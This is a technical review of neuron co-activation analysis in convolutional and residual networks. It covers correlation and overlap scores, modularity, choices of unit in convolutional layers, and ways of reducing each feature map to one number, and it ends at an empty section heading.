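# Neuron co-activation analysis in convolutional and residual networks

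## How co-activation is measured in a fully connected layer

Co-activation analysis is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network respond together. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records how strongly each part responds to each input, and calculates a score for every pair of parts. The researcher can then use the scores to group the parts, compare the network's responses to different classes of input, or draw a map of the network. Neuroscientists analyze recordings from living brains in a similar way. *Neuronal graphs* (2020), a primer on such recordings, gives the example of the mouse auditory cortex, whose graphs have a hierarchy of modules.

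Co-activation is simplest to calculate in a fully connected layer, where each neuron produces one number per input. Convolutional and residual networks, both common designs for recognising images, do not work this way, and most methods for analysing them adapt the calculation used for fully connected layers.

### The components of a network

An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation* with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is also its activation.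 Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is zero.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the layer below and has its own weight for each. The layer computes z = g(Wu + b), where u is the vector of incoming values, W is the matrix of weights with one row per neuron, b contains one constant per neuron, and g is a function such as ReLU. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that this operation treats all the axes of an image alike and ignores which pixels are neighbours.

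Convolution preserves that arrangement. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For one input, the resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. A channel is the set of outputs from one filter at all positions, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 channels. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and the edges aren't padded, an image of width i and a filter of width k produce a feature map of width i − k + 1. Dumoulin and Visin write the convolution of a 4×4 image with a 3×3 filter as a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Only 36 of its 64 entries can be nonzero, and those 36 repeat the same nine weights, whereas a fully connected layer of the same shape would have 64 separate weights.

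Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For each activation x, the step subtracts the mean over a batch of inputs, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

y = γ(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a convolutional layer, all positions of a feature map share one mean and one variance. After training, the mean and variance stay fixed, so the step becomes a linear rescaling. This cannot change the size of a correlation between neurons, although a negative γ reverses its sign. The ReLU that usually follows can change the size, because the shift β determines which inputs become zero.

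A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) defines the block as y = F(x) + x, where F is two or three ordinary layers. These layers then only have to learn a correction to x. With convolutional layers, the addition runs channel by channel, so the seventh channel of the output contains the seventh channel of the input. When F(x) and x have different shapes, the block adds a learned linear projection of x instead. In this original design, a ReLU follows the addition.

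### From a table of activations to communities

The basic procedure starts with a table that has one row per input and one column per neuron. The analyst scores each pair of columns, which comes to 130,816 pairs for a layer of 512 neurons. The analyst then treats the neurons as nodes in a graph and the scores as edge weights, and looks for communities, which are groups of nodes more strongly connected to each other than to the rest.

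Pearson correlation is the usual score. For neurons a and b it is

r = Σ(aₙ − ā)(bₙ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₙ − ā)² · Σ(bₙ − b̄)²]

where n runs over the inputs and ā and b̄ are the two averages. It equals 1 when one neuron's activation is a rising linear function of the other's, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when one falls linearly as the other rises. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures whether two neurons put the inputs in the same order. Jaccard overlap discards the amounts. The analyst first sets a threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and then divides the number of inputs on which both neurons are active by the number on which at least one is.

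These scores can give conflicting results for the same pair. The table gives invented activations for four neurons on six inputs, with zero as the threshold for Jaccard overlap.

| Neuron | Activations on six inputs | Pearson with A | Spearman with A | Jaccard with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | | | |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 30 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
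| D | 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

One extreme activation lowers the Pearson correlation between neurons A and B to 0.81 but does not change the ranks. Neuron C is active on the same inputs as A but in the reverse order of strength, a difference that Jaccard overlap does not reflect. Neuron D rises and falls exactly with A but is always active, which halves the Jaccard overlap. The term "co-activation" is therefore ambiguous unless an author states which score was used.

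Correlation is undefined for a neuron that gives the same output for every input, because the neuron has no variance and the formula divides by zero. Such neurons need to be handled before scoring, and they can be the majority. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) trained fully connected networks with ten hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only 7–10% of the hidden neurons in their ordinary networks still responded to the input at the end of training. Cohen and Gilmore left the rest out of the graph, which they built from positive correlations over 1,000 test images.

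Counting scores have a different weakness in that frequently active neurons often coincide by chance. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on half of the inputs will both be active on about a quarter of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each pair's raw count with a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the two neurons' individual frequencies would produce. Pearson correlation largely avoids this problem because it subtracts each neuron's average.

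Nearly every pair of units has some correlation, so the full graph is dense, and analysts often keep only some of its edges. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), a study of language models, computes all pairwise Pearson correlations among 4,096 units over 1,000 samples and keeps the 20 strongest edges for each unit, whether positive or negative. It then applies a version of the Leiden community-detection algorithm that handles positive and negative edges separately.

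Modularity, usually written Q, measures how well a proposed division into communities fits a graph:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes i and j in the same community. Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between them, kᵢ is the total weight of the edges at node i, and m is the total edge weight in the graph. The subtracted term is the average weight between i and j in random graphs with the same node totals. For example, two triangles of nodes joined by one edge have seven edges in all. Treating each triangle as a community gives Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one community gives 0, and treating each node as its own community gives about −0.17. The Louvain algorithm, which many co-activation studies use, searches for the division with the highest Q.

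The random graph in the formula can be a poor comparison. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), the graph edges are the network's own connections. These run only between consecutive layers, whereas the random graph allows an edge between any two nodes, and Louvain broke up modules that visibly spanned the network. Co-activation graphs avoid this mismatch because any two neurons can correlate. A positive Q still needs to be compared with a null model, such as shuffled activations, before it counts as evidence of real groups.

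### Mostafa and Mondal's activation pattern graph

In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) built a version of this procedure for fully connected classifiers and tested whether the communities change with a network's performance. They expected neurons that respond strongly to a class to form a community, and the communities to become more distinct during training.

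Each graph describes one layer at one moment in training. For each class, the method averages every neuron's activation over the class's inputs and selects the 50 neurons with the highest averages. For each pair among those 50, it counts the inputs of the class on which both neurons exceed their own average for that class, then divides by the number of inputs in the class. The edge weight is the sum of these values over all classes. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, each of two neurons exceeds its class average on 500 of them, and both do so on 400. The class then contributes 0.4 to the edge weight. If the two neurons were unrelated, both would exceed their averages on about 250 images by chance, and the class would contribute about 0.25 because the score does not subtract chance overlap.

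Under the formula as written, a class contributes edges only among its own 50 neurons. Each class therefore adds a block of up to 1,225 edges whatever the network has learned, so some clustering by class is built into the graph. The overlap between blocks can vary, however, and the MNIST results on overlap support the idea. In the first hidden layer, the number of neurons selected for exactly one class, summed over the ten digits, rose from 110 at the first checkpoint to 156 at the last. The count grew for eight digits and fell slightly for two. Mostafa and Mondal got similar results when they repeated the experiments with 25 and with 100 neurons per class.

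They trained networks on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Plant Village (pictures of crop leaves). As controls, they made "Mixed" versions of the first two by randomising the labels, which leaves nothing general to learn. They saved each network at 20 points during training and measured its modularity each time, treating the neurons selected for each class as a community. The most detailed version of the measure accounts for edge weights and lets a neuron belong to several communities. The table shows how this weighted, overlapping modularity correlated with training accuracy over the 20 checkpoints.

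| Dataset | Test accuracy | Pearson correlation of modularity with training accuracy, first to last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.24% | 0.36, 0.77 |
| MNIST Mixed | 9.85% | −0.63, 0.48 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.9% | 0.56, 0.78 |
| Fashion MNIST Mixed | 10.12% | 0.43, 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.43% | 0.42, 0.78, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.02 |
| Plant Village | 79.55% | 0.24, 0.59, 0.84, 0.88, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62 |

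Mostafa and Mondal interpret the many strong positive values as evidence of a link between modularity and performance, but the controls weaken that interpretation. The second layer of the MNIST Mixed network has a correlation of 0.48, although the network classifies test images no better than chance. The first layer of Fashion MNIST Mixed has 0.43, more than the 0.36 in the first layer of the network that learned MNIST almost perfectly. With 20 independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so 0.48 would pass and 0.36 would not. But the checkpoints are not independent, because they come from a single training run, and any two quantities that both drift during the run will correlate. The training accuracy of the MNIST Mixed network ended at only 12.44%, so its modularity was probably tracking movements of a point or two around the chance level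 of 10%.

In the second layers, the values are higher for real labels (0.77 and 0.78) than for random ones (0.48 and 0.26). This is some evidence for the claim, though it rests on two pairs of networks. Community sizes differ more clearly. At the last checkpoint, the eight largest communities in the second layer of the MNIST network together held 275 neurons, compared with 61 for MNIST Mixed. This is probably because random labels give every class nearly the same average activations, so the ten selections of 50 neurons almost coincide. A small graph of this kind shows that the classes share their neurons, which one could also learn by comparing the ten lists directly.

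Mostafa and Mondal also calculated each neuron's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its activation is, and summed these values over the network. The correlation between this sum and training accuracy was between −0.87 and −0.95 on the four real datasets, and 0.22 and 0.57 on the controls. Of their two approaches, only this one distinguishes the controls from the real datasets by the sign of the correlation, and it uses no information about pairs of neurons.

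The communities found on CIFAR-10 need separate caution because they come from a network that had learned the task poorly. Its test accuracy of 43% is well above chance but far below what convolutional networks reach on the same photographs. Mostafa and Mondal state in their limitations that they used only fully connected models and that other architectures might give a more detailed picture. Their evidence therefore does not extend to the networks people normally use for images.

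### Later uses

Horta and colleagues introduced the co-activation graph for classifiers. Gross and Spieker (2025) applied it to policies, which are networks that choose an action in each state of an environment, in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. An edge weight in their graph is the correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of states. They used the Louvain algorithm to find communities of neurons and PageRank to find neurons with strong links to other well-connected neurons.

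States carry no class labels, so Gross and Spieker generated sets of states with a model checker, a program that works out exactly which states a policy can reach and whether the policy satisfies a stated property. In their main example, a simulated taxi must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. The property "finishes one job with certainty" yielded 12 states, and "finishes two jobs with certainty" yielded 206. The graphs for the two sets had modularities of 0.29 and 0.25, and their communities overlapped by about 97%. Gross and Spieker conclude that the same regions of the network process both properties. They also split the 206 states into 22 critical ones, where the choice of action matters greatly, and 184 others. The graphs for these groups had modularities of 0.25 and 0.23, and their communities overlapped by about 93%. In a second environment, with a cleaning robot, the graphs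 for two properties had modularities of 0.37 and 0.35 and their communities overlapped by 95%.

The datasets are too small for the differences in modularity to mean much. The correlation between two unrelated neurons typically differs from zero by about 0.30 over 12 independent inputs, and by about 0.07 over 206. The one-job graph is thus much noisier than the two-job graph, and noise alone could explain a gap of 0.04 in modularity. The high overlap has more than one possible explanation, because groups that stay the same for every set of states may reflect the network's fixed weights rather than either property. Gross and Spieker also give no rule for negative correlations, which their formulas for PageRank and modularity do not handle well.

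Gross and Spieker's pruning experiment is stronger because they changed the network and measured the result. PageRank had ranked the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs highest among the input features for the two-job property. When they removed the outgoing connections of those features, the probability of finishing two jobs dropped from 1 to 0.25. For the one-job property, removing the top features reduced the probability to 0. They report no comparison with removing low-ranked features, and a taxi without its passenger's destination as an input would presumably fail however the features were ranked.

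Fully connected layers are also important in language models, most of which are transformers that alternate attention modules with MLP (multilayer perceptron) modules. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical MLP module as two fully connected layers, the first of which often expands the number of dimensions fourfold. Shilov and colleagues searched for communities among these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, using ten million prompts. They recorded each neuron's estimated influence on the next word instead of its activation, kept the top five neurons in each layer for each prompt, and connected neurons that appeared together unusually often. They found thousands of candidate communities, including one of six neurons that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". On held-out prompts, communities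 of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases. The same steps of table, score, graph and communities work at a far larger scale than Mostafa and Mondal's, though the edges here record shared influence on the next word rather than joint activation.

### Three assumptions

Gross and Spieker write that co-activation graph analysis works with any layer of a network. Its formulas can be applied to any table of numbers, but their usual interpretation depends on three properties of fully connected layers.

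Each unit in a fully connected layer gives a single number per input, while a convolutional channel gives a whole grid. Cohen and Gilmore trained a small convolutional network on the 28×28 images of MNIST, and its first layer has 32 filters of size 3×3 without padding. Each channel therefore produces 26×26 = 676 numbers per image, and it is unclear which single number to enter in that channel's column. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for the entire filter and others for one position in the feature map. Language models raise a similar problem, because an MLP neuron has a separate activation for every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues avoid it by recording only at the last token.

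The analysis also assumes that each unit has its own weights. Two neurons in a fully connected layer share their inputs but have separate rows in W, so a strong correlation between them reflects how training changed both rows, as well as any structure in the data. In a convolutional layer, all positions in a feature map use the same filter. With a 3×3 filter and a stride of one, neighbouring positions also share six of their nine inputs in each input channel. The correlation between them therefore comes largely from the layer's design, and an analyst who treats positions as separate neurons will find communities of neighbours in almost any network.

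Finally, the analysis assumes that an activation is computed by one layer alone. In an ordinary network, earlier layers affect a layer's activations only through that layer's own weights. A residual block outputs F(x) + x, which also includes the block's input directly. He et al. found that the learned functions F generally have small responses, so much of the activation recorded after the addition may come from the block's input. Recordings of the same channel before and after the block can therefore correlate strongly even when the layers between them contributed almost nothing.

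## Choosing what counts as one unit in a convolutional layer

Before scoring pairs in a convolutional layer, an analyst has to decide which numbers in the channels' grids form one unit. Most studies treat each channel as a unit. An analyst can also rewrite the layer as a fully connected one and treat every number as a separate neuron. This is mathematically valid, but it takes a great deal of computation, and the groups it finds mostly reflect the layout of the image.

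### A convolution as a fully connected layer

Dumoulin and Visin's small matrix, with its nine repeated weights, has a structure that convolutions share in general. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) describe a convolution as a fully connected layer with two restrictions: locality, which limits each output to a small box of neighbouring inputs, and weight sharing across positions. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) calls the resulting matrix doubly-block Toeplitz. A Toeplitz matrix has the same value along each diagonal. In a doubly-block Toeplitz matrix, blocks repeat along the diagonals, and each block is itself Toeplitz.

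The first layer of He and colleagues' residual networks shows the scale of such a matrix. It applies 64 filters of size 7×7 to a 224×224-pixel colour image, moving two pixels at a time, and produces 64 feature maps of 112×112. As a fully connected layer, it has 150,528 inputs and 802,816 outputs, so W has about 120 billion entries. At most one in 1,024 of them is nonzero, and the roughly 118 million nonzero entries contain only 9,408 separate weights.

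d'Ascoli and colleagues converted entire networks in this way. The converted network computes exactly the same function, although it can take several orders of magnitude more memory. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, point out that residual connections can also be converted, by adding dummy neurons that copy earlier activations forward. The procedure for fully connected layers can therefore run on any of these networks. But each copying neuron would correlate perfectly with its original, and each filter in the first layer would become 12,544 neurons.

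The 802,816 neurons form about 3.2 × 10¹¹ pairs. Storing a four-byte score for each pair would take about 1.3 terabytes for this layer alone. The layer's 64 channels form only 2,016 pairs.

The larger number also creates a statistical problem. Suppose all activations were independent and normally distributed, and the analyst used 1,000 images. About 600,000 pairs of neurons would still have a correlation above 0.15 or below −0.15 by chance. Among 2,016 pairs of channels, the expected number of such correlations would be less than 0.01.

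### Why neighbouring positions correlate

The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the input that can affect its activation. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) derives how overlapping receptive fields make neighbouring positions correlate, using a one-dimensional convolution with three weights and independent inputs. If every input has variance σ², two neighbouring outputs have covariance σ²(w₁w₂ + w₂w₃). Dividing by the variance of a single output gives the correlation:

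r = (w₁w₂ + w₂w₃) / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

With three equal weights, the correlation r between neighbouring outputs is 2/3. With weights of −1, 2 and −1, it is −2/3. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, neighbouring outputs are uncorrelated, but outputs two positions apart have a correlation of −1/2. An untrained network given random noise would show the same correlations before its ReLU.

Real images add a second source of correlation because nearby pixels tend to be similar. Suppose neighbouring pixels correlate at 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. For the filter with three equal weights, the correlation between neighbouring outputs rises from 0.67 to 0.97. Outputs three positions apart share no inputs, yet they now correlate at 0.80. *Spatial Correlation and Value Prediction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses this regularity to save computation.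 Adjacent activations tend to have close values, zeros in particular, so a program can skip some convolutions.

Two positions can be related even when their correlation is low. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that filter responses to natural images can be linearly uncorrelated and still depend on each other, because a large response at one place predicts a wider spread of responses nearby. A single score per pair also averages over images, though the dependence can vary between them, for example depending on whether the two positions cover the same object or lie on either side of its border.

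The overlap between neighbours' receptive fields changes with depth. *Investigating Convolutional Neural Networks using Spatial Orderness* (2019) notes that receptive fields depend on depth and that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, reduces the overlap. In the first layer of He and colleagues' networks, horizontal neighbours share 5 of the 7 pixel columns in their receptive fields, or 71%. After the max pooling that follows, they share 7 of 11, or 64%. Two further 3×3 convolutions raise this to 23 of 27, or 85%. An analyst comparing position-neurons across layers would therefore find changes in correlation that come only from filter and step sizes.

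### What happens when an object moves

An object rarely appears in the same place in two photographs. When its position changes, the same channel responds at a different position, and that response comes from a different neuron in the converted network.

Suppose a layer has a wheel channel and a window channel, each with four positions. Half the images contain a car, which appears equally often at each position. Both channels have an activation of 1 at the car's position and 0 elsewhere. The wheel and window neurons at position 1 correlate perfectly. The wheel neurons at positions 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.14, although they share weights and respond to the same feature. Community detection on the positive correlations would find four groups, one for each position. If the analyst instead records whether each channel responded anywhere in the image, the two channels correlate perfectly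 and form a single group of car features.

d'Ascoli and colleagues provide some evidence that neurons at different positions stay similar even when training allows them to specialise, although they were studying why convolutional networks learn images so well. They converted a network with three convolutional layers at various points in its training on CIFAR-10, then trained the converted versions further without either restriction. The weights outside the original boxes never exceeded 8% of the total, measured by vector length, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. In the first-layer filters they display, the original weights hardly changed, so neurons at different positions remained close copies of each other. The network was small and the further training used a low learning rate, so larger networks might behave differently.

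### Comparing the candidate units

*Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise* (2018) treats each position in a feature map as a neuron. It sets the correlation between two neurons based on the distance between their positions and the similarity of their weights. Neurons in the same feature map have identical weights, so only the distance matters for them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that gives one number per input. This includes a neuron at one position, a channel once the analyst has reduced its feature map to one number, a combination of neurons, or a learned feature.

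The table compares four candidate units, with counts for the first layer of He and colleagues' networks. The regions come from dividing each feature map into a 4×4 grid.

| Unit | Question it answers | What it discards | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | Does this feature appear here when that feature appears there? | The fact that a channel's neurons all detect the same feature | 802,816 units, 3.2 × 10¹¹ pairs |
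| Channel, as one number | Do two features appear in the same images? | Where in the image each feature appears | 64 units, 2,016 pairs |
| All channels at one position | Which patches of images produce similar responses? | The rest of the image around the patch | 12,544 vectors per image |
| Region of a feature map | Do two features appear in these parts of the image? | The exact position inside each region | 1,024 units, 523,776 pairs |

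Analysts usually treat each channel as one unit because this matches how the network stores its weights. It also lets them handle convolutional and fully connected layers alike. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) averages each feature map over its positions for this reason. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) also reduces each feature map to summary numbers, and notes that different reductions reflect different properties of the channel.

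Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on an image classifier in which removing one channel that responded to snow reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. This result supports treating a channel as one unit, although many channels have no such clear meaning.

Each position in a convolutional layer has a vector of activations, one per channel, and grouping these vectors sorts image patches rather than channels. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) took the vector at one random position in each of a million images, arranged these vectors on a two-dimensional map and averaged those that were close together. The map of one middle layer has areas for animal heads, water and printed text. Such a map shows which combinations of channels occur, but not which pairs of channels respond together across the whole dataset.

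An analyst can use the same vectors to score pairs of channels by making each position a row of the activation table. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) does this because the same filters process every small patch as a separate input. For the first layer of He and colleagues' networks, 1,000 images yield 12,544,000 rows and 64 columns. Neighbouring positions correlate, so these rows are far from independent. The usual formula, which assumes independent rows, gives a correlation a random error of about 0.0003 for 12,544,000 rows and 0.03 for 1,000. The true error lies between the two, often much nearer 0.03 when whole images differ from each other.

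Using one position per image avoids this problem, but the choice of position affects the results. A random position often falls on the background. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore also tried choosing the position with the longest vector, where the channels responded most strongly overall. They trained 100 copies of an 18-layer residual network from different random starting weights and measured how much the layers within each copy differed from one another. The patterns of differences correlated at about 0.91 between copies. One vector per image can therefore give a reproducible summary of a layer, though they did not test which channels belong together.

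Regions are a compromise between channels and single positions. A fixed grid is simple, but an object that crosses a grid line still falls in a different unit. Purvine and colleagues also selected positions by content, using a program that separates the foreground of an image from its background. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) lets each node's position vary from image to image. It estimates each node's position from those of related nodes in the layer above, and expresses all positions as coordinates on the input image so that layers of different sizes are comparable. Such a node can follow a moving object, but the analyst has to fit an additional model before calculating any scores.

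### Layers that need extra care

Dumoulin and Visin explain that an ordinary convolution applies a different kernel to each input feature map and adds up the results. A depthwise convolution leaves out the addition, so each output channel depends on only one input channel. A grouped convolution divides the input channels into sets and connects each output channel to one set. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters, an ordinary convolution has 36,864 weights, a grouped convolution with four groups has 9,216, and a depthwise convolution has 576.

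The channel is still a reasonable unit in grouped and depthwise layers, but the communities may simply reproduce how the channels are wired. In a layer with four groups of 16 channels, 480 of the 2,016 channel pairs lie within a group, and the two channels in each of those pairs share all their inputs. The analyst should compare the communities with the wiring groups before interpreting them. In a depthwise layer, each output channel is a filtered version of its input channel, so a strong correlation between the two is also unsurprising.

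A 1×1 convolution combines channels without combining positions. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes it as a linear transformation of the input channels. It works like a fully connected layer applied separately at every position, so it adds no overlap between neighbouring units' receptive fields beyond what earlier layers created.

These layers can still make channels correlate if the layer has more outputs than inputs. In the early blocks of He and colleagues' 50-layer network, the last convolution turns 64 channels into 256. Before the block adds its input, the 256 activations at each position are linear combinations of 64 numbers, so they cannot all be uncorrelated. If each position is a row of the data, the root-mean-square correlation between different channels must be at least √(3/255), or about 0.11, whatever weights the network has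 learned.

Many layers pad their input with zeros to keep the output the same size, which affects positions near the border. With a 3×3 filter, a neuron in the corner receives five zeros and four real values from each input channel. Positions that touch the padding make up 7% of a 56×56 feature map but 49% of a 7×7 one. If each position is a row in the activation matrix, the shared effect of the border can make unrelated channels correlate. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* avoids the edges when sampling, which works well for large feature maps. On a 7×7 map, however, the zeros reach the centre after four successive 3×3 layers, so no position is entirely free of the effect.

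Some networks concatenate the channels of several layers. An Inception module, for example, runs filters of different sizes in parallel and joins their outputs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* treats each module as a single layer. This is convenient, but the channels have receptive fields of different sizes, and communities may group the channels by filter size. Labelling each channel with its branch makes it easy to check whether they do.

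In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, so an analysis can record the same channel several times. If a block starts with 64 channels and each of its six layers adds 32, recording all the accumulated channels after every layer produces 1,056 columns, of which only 256 are different. The copies correlate perfectly and form communities that reflect only the recording method. Recording each channel once, at the layer that produces it, avoids these duplicates.

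### When to keep position

The unit should include position if moving the content of an input would change its meaning. In ordinary photographs, a dog means the same thing wherever it appears, so the channel is the better unit. In face images aligned so that the eyes always fall in the same place, each position always covers the same part of the face. Regions are then usually preferable to single positions because they require less computation and tolerate small alignment errors. The position-neuron makes most sense in a locally connected network, which has small receptive fields but separate weights at every position.

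The two axes of an input can require different treatment. A spectrogram, for example, shows sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Moving a pattern along the time axis changes only when the sound occurs, but moving it along the frequency axis changes its pitch. A sensible unit is therefore one channel at one frequency, with its activations combined over time. With 64 channels and 40 frequency rows, this gives 2,560 units and about 3.3 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

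Some datasets fall in between, such as MNIST, whose digits are roughly centred. For these, the analyst can shift each image by a different random amount and recalculate the scores between positions in different channels. If the scores barely change, the original positions carried little information and the channel is sufficient as the unit.

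## Reducing each channel to one number per image

To give a channel a single column in the activation table, the analyst has to reduce each of its feature maps to one number. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, apply a reduction function R to every feature map, which gives each channel one number per image. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between two channels' numbers over all images. This pooled score depends on R because different reductions give weight to different kinds of response.

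### Five reductions

Let P be the number of positions in a feature map and z the activation at each position. The table applies five common reductions to three invented 8×8 maps, so P is 64. The faint map has an activation of 0.5 at 32 positions. The strong map has an activation of 8 at two positions. The mixed map, taken before a ReLU, has an activation of 1 at 16 positions and −1 at another 16. All other activations are zero.

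| Reduction | Formula | Faint map | Strong map | Mixed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of z, divided by P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximum | largest z | 0.5 | 8 | 1 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values of z | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of z² | 2.8 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Count above 0 | number of positions with z > 0 | 32 | 2 | 16 |

The mean and the L1 norm are the same for the faint map and the strong map because both reductions add up activation wherever it occurs. The maximum depends on a single position, so it suits small objects but also picks up isolated noise. The L2 norm falls between the L1 norm and the maximum because squaring gives large activations extra weight. The count measures only area and depends heavily on its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the faint map's count from 32 to 0 but leaves the strong map's at 2.

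Some of these choices make no difference to the final score. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the L1 norm is P times the mean. If all images have the same size, P is constant and the two reductions give identical correlations. Wu and colleagues also list a "global norm", which they label L2 but define as the mean of the squared activations, or the squared L2 norm divided by P. Using this instead of the L2 norm doesn't change Spearman correlation, because squaring preserves the order of the images, but it can change Pearson correlation, because squaring gives the largest values more weight.

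Activations can be negative before a ReLU, and the summaries handle negative values differently. In the mean, positive and negative activations cancel. The maximum ignores negative activations unless the whole map is negative, and the norms treat −3 and 3 alike. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) take the L1 norm of each channel's activations before the ReLU because they expect the size of a negative activation to carry information about whether a feature is present. But with this norm, an image that strongly suppresses a channel can rank as high as one that strongly excites it.

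Analysts also choose how to treat negative correlations. Suppose two channels have a correlation of −0.6. Wu and colleagues use absolute values, so the edge between the channels has a weight of 0.6. Hod and colleagues square the Spearman correlation, which would give 0.36. An analyst who keeps only positive correlations would draw no edge. A community in the first two graphs can therefore contain channels that are negatively correlated, where one tends to be high on images where the other is low.

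### How map size affects the result

Within one network, map size usually changes from layer to layer. Summing and averaging a map still give the same correlations, because the two results differ only by a constant factor for each channel. But map size does change how noise affects the maximum. If a map contains independent normal random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its expected maximum is about 2.2 for a 7×7 map and about 3.9 for a 112×112 map. A real response of 5 at one position therefore stands out less in the larger map.

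The mean has the opposite weakness. It averages out noise but also dilutes responses that cover only a few positions. Adding 5 at one position shifts the mean of the 7×7 map by about 0.7 of the mean's standard deviation, but shifts the mean of the 112×112 map by only about 0.04. In real maps, neighbouring activations correlate, so noise shrinks more slowly than in this example, and an object of fixed size covers more positions in a larger map. The loss is greatest for small features, such as an eye or a screw.

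Norms and counts create a more serious problem when images differ in size, because a larger image gives every channel a larger L1 norm, whatever the image contains. Suppose two channels have unrelated average activations, each with a standard deviation of half its mean. If the number of positions, P, also has a standard deviation of half its mean and varies independently of these averages, the channels' L1 norms correlate at 0.44. Dividing each norm by P removes this effect. The equivalent correction for a count is to use the share of positions above the threshold.

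For the last convolutional layer, the mean is often the natural choice. The residual networks of He et al. average each final feature map before the fully connected layer that scores the classes, so the mean keeps everything the classifier uses. Earlier in the network, the next layer receives the whole grid, so any single number is a simplification. A quick check is to calculate the co-activation scores with both the mean and the maximum. Pairs that correlate only under the mean may share broad, faint responses to something like background texture.

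### Evidence that pooled scores carry information

Wu and colleagues used their graphs to decide when to stop training. After each pass through the training images, they built a graph and set aside the strongest edges needed to connect all the nodes. They sorted the weights of the remaining edges and measured how much the sorted list had changed since the previous pass. They stopped training once the change no longer shrank noticeably.

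They tested the rule on the convolutional layers of a small network. Compared with the usual method of stopping when performance on held-out images stops improving, accuracy was 0.64 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 points higher on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The usual method had to hold out 10% of the training images, while the graph method trained on all of them, so some or all of the gain could come from the extra images.

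Hod and colleagues asked whether groups of channels share a function. They formed groups from either correlations or connection weights, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Removing a group reduced accuracy more than removing random channels in a disproportionate number of cases, although the average reduction wasn't always greater. The channels in a group also tended to respond to the same features of the input, but not to the same class labels. These results modestly support grouping channels by pooled scores, and are a reason not to name a group after a class without further tests.

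### Horta and colleagues' co-activation graph

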